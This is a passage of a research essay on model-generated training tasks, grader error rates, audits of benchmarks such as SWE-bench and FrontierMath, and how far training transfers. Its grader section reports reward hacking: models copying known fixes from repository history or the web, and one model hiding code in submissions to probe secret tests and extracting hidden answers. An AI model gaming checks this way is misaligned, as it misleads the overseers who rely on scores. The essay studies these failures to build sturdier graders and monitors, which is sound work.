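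Direct access to the database makes tasks on these copies easy to grade. One task is to find the cheapest apartment listed in Columbus, Ohio. The model that writes the task also writes a few lines of code that get the expected answer by sorting the listings by price and returning the first one. Chae and colleagues collected successful attempts on 97 of the copies and trained Qwen3-4B to imitate them. Its success rate on WebArena-Lite, a benchmark that uses other websites, rose from 7.9% to 13.9%.

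*ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li et al., 2026) reports the lowest price, $80 for 1,040 environments, or about eight cents each. The environments are for assistants such as OpenClaw, which handle a user's email, calendar and files. The $80 covers only the cost of running Claude Sonnet 4.6. It excludes the work of designing the software that directs the model and of building the simulated services, which come from Claw-Eval, a human-built benchmark. The experiments only tested existing models on the new tasks, so they don't show that training on those tasks would help.

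The paper says its environments cost 13,800 times less than human-made ones, which implies that a human-made one costs about $1,060. It estimates that a person needs two hours per task, which works out to about $530 an hour. At the $150 an hour that Foody mentioned, the paper's environments would be about 3,900 times cheaper.

### Fixing the answer before writing the question

Agent World Model writes a request first and then works out how to check the answer. If the request is vague, several answers may be defensible. AutoGym reverses the order. One of its tasks, about a purchasing manager at a metal parts manufacturer, shows how.

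The model begins with a blueprint of the solution: select the third-quarter deliveries from metal suppliers in Asia and the Pacific, calculate what share arrived on time, look up the share that company policy requires, and compare the two. The blueprint also lists decoys. Eight records belong to suppliers that have moved to another region, twelve carry a retired product label, and one policy sets a limit of 85% for a different measure.

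The model then creates a database of 800 deliveries and 200 policies that fits the blueprint. Software follows the blueprint's steps on the database and calculates that 78 of 96 deliveries, or 81.25%, arrived on time. The policy requires 90%. The request leaves out almost all of this and is only a question about whether the region's suppliers are "actually hitting the mark this quarter".

AutoGym's grader already has the right answer, so it doesn't have to work out what "the mark" means from the request alone. It can check whether the reported share is within one percentage point of 81.25% and whether the attempt used the 90% rule. The decoys also help, because an attempt that cites 85% has used the wrong policy. A request can therefore be as vague as one a manager might write and still have an exact answer. This works less well for open-ended writing, where Noronha and colleagues still rely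 partly on a model's judgement.

The researchers control difficulty by changing how many sources the solution combines, how much the request leaves out and how many decoys there are. After the model in training has attempted a type of task several times, the software makes that type easier if the success rate is below 30% and harder if it is above 80%. To test these controls, they had Claude Opus 4.6 attempt each task eight times. They counted a task as hard if its average score was below 30% and as easy if it was 80% or more.

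| Task set | Hard | Medium | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 21.5% | 12.4% | 66.1% |
| Agent World Model | 4% | 6% | 90% |
| AutoGym, lower difficulty settings | 10% | 34.7% | 55.3% |
| AutoGym, higher difficulty settings | 39% | 10% | 51% |

The higher settings produced more hard tasks than the experts did. But the lower settings may be better for training, because they produced over three times as many medium tasks, which reliably give a mixture of successes and failures.

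Generating a task with AutoGym costs $2 to $5. Noronha and colleagues estimate that an expert would take 60 to 90 minutes per task and cost $500 to $1,000, which implies a rate of at least $330 an hour. But the $2 to $5 doesn't include the time of the people who inspected every task that the researchers kept for the comparison above. If an inspection took 20 minutes at $150 an hour (both invented figures), it would cost $50, at least ten times as much as generating the task. The total would still be far below the experts' price, but human work would grow with the number of tasks.

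There is little evidence that AutoGym's tasks improve a model. The researchers trained one model with 8 billion weights on 600 instruction-following tasks, and its score on those tasks rose steadily over 500 training steps. They report no results on human-written tests.

### Many tasks of one kind

In *Endless Terminals*, Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026) generated tasks for one setting, the terminal, where a user types commands to a computer. Their software randomly picks a category, a level of complexity and a situation, such as an engineer searching through error logs. A model writes a matching request, along with a hidden record of the exact files and results. It then builds the starting environment in a container and writes tests for the finished state. The software confirms that these tests fail before anyone has done the work. OpenAI's o3 then attempts the task 16 times, and the researchers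 discard the task if every attempt fails. They kept about half of the tasks, 3,255 in all.

They trained three small models on these tasks and measured them on new tasks from the same software and on TerminalBench 2.0, which people wrote:

| Model | Generated tasks, before and after | TerminalBench 2.0, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0% → 18.2% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7% → 53.3% | 2.2% → 3.4% |
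| Qwen3-8B, already trained on terminal work | 42.6% → 59.0% | 1.1% → 6.7% |

The models learned the generated tasks well, but little of this learning carried over to TerminalBench, where the best result amounts to about six of 89 tasks. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are more like programming competition problems than the vague requests people make. The strongest of the three models solved none of the benchmark's mathematics or machine learning tasks, perhaps because the software generated too few of that kind.

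*RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) had a model write programs that generate puzzles, rather than write the puzzles individually. Given a keyword such as "dynamic programming", Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 wrote a program that creates a puzzle at a chosen difficulty, puts it into words and checks an answer. In one such puzzle, the task is to find the route with the smallest total through a grid of numbers, from the top left corner to the bottom right, moving only right or down. The grid is four by four at the second of five difficulty levels, with 20 possible routes, and seven by seven at the fifth, with 924. The program finds the best route almost instantly in both cases, while a model that reasons in words has to keep track of many sums.

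The researchers requested eight programs for each of about 100 keywords. They removed any program that another check by the model found faulty, and any whose puzzles did not become harder for Claude as the difficulty setting rose. The remaining 418 programs produced 16,000 training puzzles. Training on them raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on several outside tests:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
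| BIG-Bench Hard, varied reasoning problems | 65.9 | 75.2 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a harder version | 11.2 | 14.3 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 9.8 | 14.0 |

The mathematics results are more independent than the BIG-Bench Hard results, because He and colleagues took some of their keywords from BIG-Bench Hard problems. The result on the harder version is also less impressive than it looks, since always giving the most common answer to each type of question scores 13.1.

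Two further experiments help explain the gains. When Claude wrote the answers itself instead of writing programs to check them, the trained model reached only 68.8 on BIG-Bench Hard. Using a greater variety of programs also seemed to help. The researchers kept the total number of puzzles at about 16,000 and varied the number of programs. The model scored 75.2 with 400 programs, 69.9 with 100 and 71.2 with 25. Because the score was higher with 25 programs than with 100, some of the differences may be due to which programs the researchers happened to select.

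### Models that set problems for themselves

In these studies, one model writes the tasks and another trains on them. In self-play, the model that writes the tasks also learns from how well they work. The best-known example of self-play is *Absolute Zero* (Zhao et al., 2025).

A single model alternates between setting problems and solving them. To set a problem, it writes a short Python program and an input. Software runs the program to get the output, and rejects programs that crash, use forbidden functions or give different results when rerun. Each problem hides one of these three parts, so the model has to predict the output, find an input that produces the output, or write a program that matches several examples. Running the code shows whether the answer is right.

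The setter's reward depends on the share p of the solver's attempts that succeed:

reward = 1 − p if p is between 0 and 1, and 0 if p is exactly 0 or 1

So the setter earns nothing for a problem that the solver always or never solves, and most for one that it rarely solves. *R-Zero*, which Huang and colleagues published later in 2025, gives the setter the highest reward when the solver succeeds half the time:

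reward = 1 − 2 × |p − ½|

| Share of attempts that succeed | Reward in *Absolute Zero* | Reward in *R-Zero* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/8 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7/8 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first rule suits group-relative training, in which a rare success has the largest effect on the weights. But it also rewards a faulty problem that the solver gets right only by luck, so it needs reliable checking. *R-Zero* poses mathematics problems in words and has no program to check the answers. It treats the solver's most common answer as correct, and p is the share of attempts that agree with it. As the problems became harder over three rounds, the share of those answers that were actually correct fell from 79% to 63%.

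Zhao and colleagues report that a coding model with 7 billion weights gained about 10 points on average across coding and mathematics tests without training on any human-written problems. The researchers still chose the three types of problem, wrote the prompts and set the rules for valid programs. The model had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code.

The approach is limited to problems whose answers software can check. Chae and colleagues extend it somewhat by having a model practise repeatedly on a copy of one website, whose database supplies the answers, but a legal memo has no equivalent source of answers.

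### What people still supplied

The studies differ in how much they leave to people:

| Study | Task-writing model | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5 | 100 website names, filters, prompts for each stage, a rule against tasks that require logging in |
| Chae and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | the list of websites and their screenshots, criteria for difficulty, ratings of a sample |
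| ClawEnvKit | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | the benchmark that its services come from, 15 types of check, safety rules |
| Noronha and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | the subject and tools, a list of reasoning patterns, difficulty settings, inspection of every task kept for the comparison |
| Gandhi and colleagues | not named | the choice of terminal work, categories and situations, the rule for discarding tasks |
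| He and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | some of the keywords, the criteria for reviewing programs, the filter for difficulty |
| *Absolute Zero* | the model in training | three problem types, prompts, rules for valid programs |

People also wrote most of the benchmarks used to test whether training had worked. But most of the human work in the table, apart from AutoGym's inspections, happened once per system rather than once per task. The same prompts and filters could generate ten times as many environments, although a developer would need new prompts and filters for work that requires a different kind of check.

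### Whether a model can write tasks at its own limit

These studies trained only small models, with 3 to 14 billion weights, and usually used a much stronger model to write or filter the tasks. The results therefore show that a developer behind the leaders can get useful tasks from a leading model, which Foody also accepts, but not that the best model can write tasks that improve itself.

Gandhi and colleagues admit that their filter limits the difficulty of their tasks to what o3 can solve. The filter discards about half of the candidate tasks, and o3 solves about another quarter every time it tries. o3 could still learn from the remaining quarter or so, which it solves on some attempts but not others. As it improved on them, however, the software would have to generate harder tasks. o3 would fail every attempt at some of these, and the filter can't distinguish them from impossible tasks.

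Writing the solution first avoids this problem, just as a program can plant a bug it could not have found. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote AutoGym's tasks, and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 did badly on 39% of those at the higher settings. A model can also get around the limit by writing a puzzle program, which can calculate an answer the model could not have worked out in words.

Both methods are better at raising the difficulty of some kinds of work than others. Hidden records and decoys train a model to search carefully, and larger grids train it to keep track of more steps. Neither gives it knowledge that the task-writing model lacks. If the task-writing model can't identify the clause that would worry an experienced lawyer, it can't hide that clause in a contract and reward another model for finding it. These results do little to weaken the case for human experts in such work.

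### Choosing existing data

Automation has gone furthest in data curation. Developers used to filter web text mainly with hand-written rules, such as a minimum page length. Penedo and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, instead had Llama 3, a large open model, rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Running Llama 3 on the whole 15-trillion-token collection would have been too expensive, so they trained a much smaller model to imitate its ratings and used that model to score every page.

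Keeping only pages that scored at least 3 left 1.3 trillion tokens. A test model trained on these pages scored 37% on MMLU, an exam in many academic subjects, compared with 33% for one trained on the same amount of unselected text. On ARC, a test of school science, the scores were 57% and 46%. People wrote the rating instructions and chose the cut-off, but nobody had to read the pages one by one.

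Developers must also decide how much of each kind of text to train on. In *RegMix* (2024), Liu and colleagues trained 512 tiny models on different mixtures of sources, such as web pages, books and code. They fitted a formula that predicts a model's error from the proportions and used it to find the most promising mixture. A model a thousand times larger, trained on that mixture, did better than 64 models of the same size trained on other mixtures.

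Systems that generate tasks include similar filters. Agent World Model compares service descriptions numerically to remove near-duplicates. Selection is easier to automate than task-writing, partly because mistakes do less harm. One bad page among billions may be used in training only once, but a bad grader can reward the same mistake in thousands of attempts.

### What developers disclose

AI developers rarely say how many of their training tasks were written by models. Wang and colleagues note that the Chinese developer DeepSeek and Alibaba's Tongyi laboratory have both described systems for generating environments but have not released the systems or the environments.

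DeepSeek's 2025 report on its V3.2 model lists about 85,000 tasks for training the model to act with tools. Models wrote the instructions for roughly 50,000 web-search tasks and 4,400 general tasks, or about 64% of the total. DeepSeek took the rest from existing material, mainly coding problems. Only the 4,400 general tasks, about 5%, also used environments that a model had created. The others used real search engines, code repositories and programming tools. DeepSeek therefore relied on models much more to write instructions than to build environments.

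No leading American developer seems to have published a similar breakdown. The AutoGym paper comes from Amazon's AI group, but it doesn't say whether Amazon has trained a released model on such tasks. Even a published share wouldn't show how much of a model's improvement came from model-written tasks. If a developer generated a million simple tasks with models and bought 10,000 difficult ones from experts, models would have written 99% of its tasks, even if most of the improvement came from the other 1%.

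## Whether the graders can be trusted

A task is useful for training only if its grader scores answers correctly, whether a model generated the task for a few cents or an expert spent a week writing it. If models write much worse graders than experts do, developers will still need the experts. If both make many mistakes, who can find and fix them matters more than who wrote the grader.

### Why small error rates matter on hard tasks

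Suppose that 3% of a model's attempts at a hard task truly succeed. The grader accepts all of these, but it also wrongly accepts 5% of the failures. Out of 10,000 attempts, 300 succeed and 9,700 fail, and the grader accepts 485 of the failures. Training then rewards 785 attempts, of which only 300, or 38%, are genuine. In general:

genuine share = p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of attempts that truly succeed, and f is the share of failures that the grader accepts.

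| Attempts that truly succeed | Genuine share if f = 5% | Genuine share if f = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% |
| 20% | 83% | 96% |
| 3% | 38% | 76% |
| 1% | 17% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% |

A grader that works well on easy tasks can therefore be nearly useless on hard ones, because hard tasks produce many more failures that it might wrongly accept. At a success rate of 3%, the grader could accept no more than about one failure in 290 if 90% of the rewarded attempts are to be genuine. If the grader in the example also rejected half of the real successes, the genuine share would fall from 38% to 24%.

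A developer can't easily tell from the pass rate whether a grader is accepting wrong answers. Builders who want a pass rate of at least 2–3% are partly trying to exclude impossible tasks. But an impossible task would meet that standard if its grader accepted 5% of failed attempts, and every attempt it rewarded would be wrong.

The damage also depends on which failures the grader accepts. A repaired calendar function that gives wrong weekdays only after the year 2100 is nearly right, and rewarding it does little harm. But if the accepted failures all use the same shortcut, training makes that shortcut more common, so f rises.

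### A model that looks up the fix

Reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the work, is often simple. Builders make many coding tasks from real bugs that programmers have since fixed, by returning the repository to its state just before the fix. Unless they also clean the stored history, it can still give access to later changes, according to Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*. A model can find the fix there and copy it, and the grader records a success because the tests pass.

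Jain at Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, had a model read 731 attempts by Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real changes to software. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that Opus found the fix on the public web in 57% of the attempts and searched the repository's history in 9%. On a related benchmark, one model couldn't reproduce a bug because the installed copy of the program was newer than the fix. It inferred that someone had already fixed the bug and went looking for the fix.

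Jain then removed the history, blocked most internet access and ran the benchmark again. Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Opus had looked up the answer in 63% of its successful attempts, which accounted for about 55 points of its original score. It lost only 14 points, so it could probably have fixed most of those bugs by itself. A model that often cheats may still have the skill being tested, but the grader is rewarding something other than that skill.

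Newer models do not always cheat more. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026), a study for Scale AI, used models to judge 3,810 successful attempts. For each developer, it compared models on the SWE-bench Pro tasks that all of them had passed. Among Anthropic's models, the rate of deliberate cheating rose from 24% of tasks for Opus 4.7 to 73% for the later Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra.

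The researchers did not give every model the same access to the repository's history or the internet, so some of the fall in these comparisons may reflect better-sealed environments. The judges were reasonably accurate in a small check. Two of the researchers labelled 39 attempts by hand and agreed on 31, and the judges gave the same verdict on all 31.

Such shortcuts are more serious when they occur during training. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team trained one of its models on coding tasks with and without a monitor. The monitor read each attempt's commands, file edits and network requests, and the team reduced the reward for suspicious attempts, such as those that opened the original repair on the web. The table shows the average results across three versions of SWE-bench.

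| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with no detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Total that passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The model trained without the monitor looked better on the tests alone, although it did far less honest work. But the team measured cheating with the same monitor it used in training, so any shortcut the monitor misses counts as honest work. To limit this, another model regularly reviews recent attempts for new tricks, which the team adds to the monitor's list.

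### Closing the loopholes

When Luo and colleagues repaired three faulty tasks, they found that blocking the exact exploit in their records was not enough, because a model could reach the same information another way. They therefore also ran new attempts on each repaired task and checked how the successful ones worked. No attempt against the final repairs reached the protected information. A founder whom Barber and Denain interviewed likewise said that a robust grader takes "many many iterations".

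*Multi-step SWE* (2026) shows how much work goes into a modern coding grader. Its graders rebuild the program from the model's source code instead of using a finished file. They run the program under an account that can't read the expected answers or change the score, and they give zero if any tests fail to run. Some of the official tests are public, so a model could copy their expected outputs into its program. To guard against this, the graders also use altered versions of those tests, with outputs the model has never seen. The builders attacked their own graders before release.

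Models can carry out some of these attacks. Luo and colleagues describe earlier research in which one model looked for ways to cheat, a second repaired the grader, and a third confirmed that honest solutions still passed. The researchers found that 16% of 1,968 tasks could be cheated using the task description alone. On one benchmark, the repairs reduced the attacker's success rate from 62% to zero. Xiaomi also used a model to search for leaks in the environments it used to train MiMo-V2.6.

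Someone still has to decide what counts as cheating. Looking up a known fix is sensible in most programming jobs, and Jain notes that some benchmarks deliberately test how well a model uses the material available to it. A person can decide this once for a whole class of tasks, which takes much less work than reading every attempt.

### Faults in tests that people wrote

Several well-known benchmarks indicate how reliable human graders are. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faulty problems from the original SWE-bench. Three software experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) describes a new audit.

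The audit covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked the faults they reported. The audit found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of these problems, or about 82. That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed, but the 82 mean that at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems were faulty.

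The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. One problem, for example, was to change a tool that draws diagrams of programs. The tests tried to load a function named get_annotation, which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. Another 18.8% of the problems had tests for things that weren't in the description. In one of these, the tests covered three errors in a mathematical function, but the description covered only one.

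Such faults can reward a model for what it remembers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one of them, its written reasoning included details from the release notes of the software it was repairing, which helped it guess a requirement that the description didn't state.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice too a few months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In one review, models ran tests and explored the code before a researcher made the final decision, which gave 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. In the other, five engineers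 reviewed each flagged task and together identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the tasks that the filter had passed, so both could have missed other broken tasks.

The best models had reached 80.3% on this benchmark. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed some of the broken ones. A model can do this because some broken tests accept incomplete work, or by remembering the answer or looking it up. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the history.

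FrontierMath shows that expert authors and exact answers don't prevent errors. Mathematicians wrote its questions, which can take a researcher hours or days, and other mathematicians reviewed them. When Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, had people review a random sample again, they found errors in about one problem in 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that a later AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch followed it with a human review. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total, according to the change log in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

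| Benchmark | What the audit covered | Share with faults | How models helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 problems, chosen because o3 often failed them | 59.4% | o3's attempts determined the sample, and engineers found the faults |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 public tasks, with close review of 286 | 27.4% or 34.1% | an automated filter screened the tasks, and models investigated those it flagged |
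| FrontierMath | 350 problems | 42% | models helped to flag likely errors before the human review |

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) reports that the maintainers of a fourth benchmark, Terminal-Bench, revised 28 of its 89 tasks after users reviewed them. Many people have inspected these prominent benchmarks. Ordinary training tasks probably get less scrutiny, although developers don't publish audits of them.

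Faults are most common among the tasks that models fail. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 tasks are impossible. A model that solves 60% of the other 900 fails 460 tasks in total, of which 22% are impossible. A model that solves 90% of them fails 190, of which 53% are impossible. At 98%, the share is 85%. The Qwen team found in its own data that tasks its model never solved were much more often of low quality. A developer that looks for hard tasks among a model's failures will therefore collect a larger share of broken ones as the model improves.

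### Faults in environments that models wrote

Models make a different kind of mistake when they build environments. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a model generate 500 websites, such as shops, banks and clinics, with 6,842 tasks. Each page looked plausible, but the pages often didn't work together. A link might lead nowhere, a product might have two prices, or a form might have no submit button. The websites had 12.4 defects each on average, and only 48.6% of the tasks could be completed at all.

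The researchers' software first checks links and database entries with fixed rules. Models then look for implausible content, contradictions between pages and tasks that can't be finished. The software repairs what they find and repeats the process until every task appears to have a working solution. Zhang and colleagues compared this with simpler checks on the same websites:

| Checking method | Tasks with a working solution | Tasks people completed | Minutes per website |
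|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | 36.9% | – |
| Fixed rules | 53.2% | 27.2% | 0.5 |
| One review by GPT-4 | 70.4% | 54.3% | 12 |
| Majority vote of five reviews | 79.6% | 69.1% | 35 |
| Full checking and repair | 94.8% | 91.4% | 18 |

The figures for human users matter most because they don't depend on the software's search for a solution. They also show that fixed rules alone can make a website look better without making it more usable.

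The checks also improved training. A small program, with fewer than 10 million weights, completed 58.7% of tasks on new generated websites after training with the full system. Without the check for impossible tasks, the share of workable tasks fell to 75.6% and the trained program's success rate fell to 38.5%. The effect might be different for a large language model.

The 48.6% success rate is poor, but it is for unchecked output. Systems such as Agent World Model already run each piece of code and send errors back to the model. After full checking, only about 5% of tasks were still impossible, while roughly 30% of tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because buying something from a simulated shop is much simpler than changing a large program, and a solvable task can still have a grader that accepts wrong answers. Even so, the study suggests that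 models can remove most impossible tasks, a common fault, without a person reading every task.

### Models and people judging the same work

To test Foody's claim that models can't write criteria for work at the limit of their ability, researchers could have experts and the best model each write graders for the same tasks, then train a copy of the model with each set. None of the studies here does this. Some compare experts and models as judges, which is closer to quality control than to writing graders.

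In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, the engineers' judgements overlapped with the models' fault categories in 74% of cases. The engineers formed their judgements before seeing the models' analysis. The two differed most on tests that accept incomplete work. Engineers chose this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the model-assisted review did so in only 4.1%. This gap matters because wrongly accepted failures do the most damage on hard tasks.

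The Qwen team compared a model's reviews of coding tasks with human labels, using a score out of 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Across various settings, the model scored 91 to 95 at judging whether the instructions were clear, but only 75 to 81 at judging whether the tests matched them. The second judgement is harder because the model has to work out from the code what each test would accept. Showing it the correct fix helped, so information that a task's builder already has can partly make up for the model's limited ability.

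The results for rubrics are less encouraging. The Qwen team had models score eight other models on 671 web design tasks, using a checklist of about 26 items for each task. The resulting ranking was close to the human one, with a correlation of 0.81 to 0.91. But on pairs of individual designs, the model and human verdicts agreed only 34–41% of the time. Ties probably explain some of the disagreement, since random guesses would agree half the time if every pair had a winner. Errors on individual designs can cancel out in a ranking based on hundreds of tasks, but they still matter for training, because reinforcement learning depends on comparing individual attempts at the same task.

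The models in training also learned to exploit some of these judges. When a judge was given only code and still images, the models raised their scores by writing longer and longer code. The Qwen team then built a judge that clicks, scrolls and fills in forms on the finished page. With this judge, code length stayed stable and test scores rose higher. In a separate experiment, the team used the judge to choose the best of four designs for each task and trained a model on the chosen designs, which raised its score on a human-rated test from 78 to 84. The improvement came from letting the judge observe more, without an expert having to write a better definition of good design.

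### When checking is easier than solving

People who expect models to write their own tasks often rely on the idea that checking an answer is easier than finding it. Formal proofs are the clearest case. Lean is a programming language for mathematics that lets a program check every step of a proof, and Epoch AI has used it to assemble 68 unsolved problems. When a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a grader that accepts 5% of failures would give 98% of its rewards to wrong answers. If almost no wrong proofs pass, a success is trustworthy even at that rate.

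Lean can only check a proof of the statement it is given. Models translated 18 of Epoch's 68 statements into Lean, and Epoch warns that these translations may contain errors. A flawless proof of a mistranslated statement doesn't solve the original problem. Epoch calls checking proofs written in ordinary prose extremely labour-intensive. In First Proof, a test described in Nature, a jury of specialist mathematicians assessed four AI systems' answers to ten research-level problems.

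Tasks with planted bugs or hidden answers are easy to grade because the builder knows something the model does not. This works only while the information stays hidden. If a builder saves the working version in a repository and then adds the bug, the repository's history contains the answer.

Outside these cases, checking may be as hard as the work itself. The Qwen team argues that, for today's coding models, checking a complex solution has become harder than producing one. Its main reason is that people rarely state everything they want, and often notice an omission only when they see a result they dislike. The team considers tests and model judges easy to run, but it finds tests shallow and model judges open to exploitation. It considers expert reviewers reliable but too slow. The team's claim about checking is probably too strong for a small bug with good tests. It is more convincing for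 an entire program, where, as a researcher told Barber and Denain, many solutions pass the tests but some involve better engineering decisions.

A grader can check that a slide deck has ten slides and that every figure matches the spreadsheet, but not whether the argument would persuade a particular board of directors. In legal work, a rubric can include the answer when the documents determine it, as they do for the maximum liability of the two shipping companies in Foody's example. But whether a client should settle a case depends on what the other side and the court will do, and experienced lawyers may disagree. Models can learn to satisfy a rubric for such advice, but the score reflects the opinion of whoever wrote the rubric.

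Judging research is at least as hard. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff had to read the designs to decide whether any were useful, because an automated check that the code ran would not have shown this. To train models to choose good research projects, AI developers will have to find a way to score each choice before anyone knows how the project turns out.

People can sometimes supply such judgements without writing any tasks. The Qwen team collected 125,528 working sessions between a coding assistant and engineers at the company, and had a model infer from each follow-up reply whether the engineer was satisfied. Only 3.5% of the replies were positive, 20.0% were negative and the rest were neutral. Training on this feedback raised the score on one private benchmark by 13.3 points. The engineers were doing their normal jobs, so giving the feedback took almost no extra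 effort. Such feedback is available only for work that people already give to models and can assess themselves.

### Three readings of one model

Doubts about graders also affect the evidence for how fast AI is improving. When METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to learn about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

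The result depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the usual rule puts the model about level with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Counting the cheating as success puts it far ahead of both. The two estimates, 11.3 and 270 hours, are 4.6 doublings apart, or about 18 months of progress at four months per doubling.

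The usual rule of counting cheating as failure assumes that the model would otherwise have failed, but Jain's experiment suggests that models often cheat on tasks they could solve. Counting cheating as success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why that interval is so wide. METR could resolve this by repairing the tasks and rerunning them, but the model might then find new loopholes.

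METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, it concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

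## How far training carries over to tasks nobody wrote

How many tasks people must write depends on transfer, the improvement a model gets on some tasks from training on others. Suppose a model needs 100 practice tasks to learn each of 1,000 kinds of office work. Without transfer, people have to write 100,000 tasks. If practice on the other kinds teaches nine-tenths of what each kind requires, each needs only 10 tasks of its own, and the total falls to 10,000.

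Training can transfer to similar tasks or to very different ones. A model that has practised filing expense reports in one program might improve at harder reports in the same program, at reports in a rival program, or at reviewing contracts. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, a study from Meta, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) call transfer in-domain when the new tasks resemble the old ones, as with shopping on eBay after training on Amazon, and cross-domain when the tools and goals differ substantially, as with shopping and mathematics. They write that much of the published evidence that reinforcement learning (RL) generalises concerns in-domain transfer. The hardest test is an environment so unfamiliar that the model has to discover its rules.

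### Training in one environment and testing in others

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained small Qwen2.5 models in one of five environments at a time and tested them in all five. Transfer from easy to hard tasks within an environment was strong. In a simulated shop, training on easy tasks alone raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on hard tasks from 17.4 to 77.5, close to the 81.4 it reached after training on hard tasks. Transfer was weaker in a question-answering environment with a search engine, where training on easy questions raised the score on hard ones from 10.4 to 21.1, compared with 27.0 after training on hard questions.

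Between environments, little carried over:

| Training environment | Gain there, in points | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop, online shopping | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA, questions with a search engine | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft, a crafting game | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld, household chores described in text | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI, a simple grid world | +21.8 | −3.2 |
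| Average | +41.5 | +3.4 |

On average, the gain in other environments was about a twelfth of the gain in the training environment, but the results varied widely. For example, training on search questions raised the shopping score by 18 points and lowered the household score by 10.

Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B in one of four environments and tested it in the others, where its performance mostly fell. Training on shopping cut its success rate on household chores from 25.8% to 10.8%. When they repeated the experiment with a version of the model that had first learned from demonstrations, its score fell in all 12 combinations of training and test environments.

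Training in some environments hurt performance on other tasks less than training in others, and realism did not explain the difference. Before training, the model succeeded at 18.0% of tasks in a simulated science laboratory. That fell to 13.0% after training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, and to 10.0% when the model was trained on more lifelike household chores instead. Liu and colleagues think that training transfers better from environments that require long plans and present a lot of information to sort through. To test the second idea, they added irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the household, shopping and Sokoban environments. The model trained on shopping then kept a 17.8% success rate at household chores, compared with 10.8% without the added details. They acknowledge that four environments are too few to be conclusive. But if they are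 right, developers who pay experts to make an environment realistic will get better performance on that kind of work and may gain little elsewhere.

Both studies used models far smaller than the leading ones and trained them in a single environment, while developers train on thousands. Training in varied environments seems to help, as it did in the Agent World Model experiments. Xi and colleagues also trained models in several environments, either together or one after another, and found that the models kept most of what they had learned earlier. Developers can therefore add environments without restarting training, although people or AI systems still have to build them.

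### From mathematics and code to law and medicine

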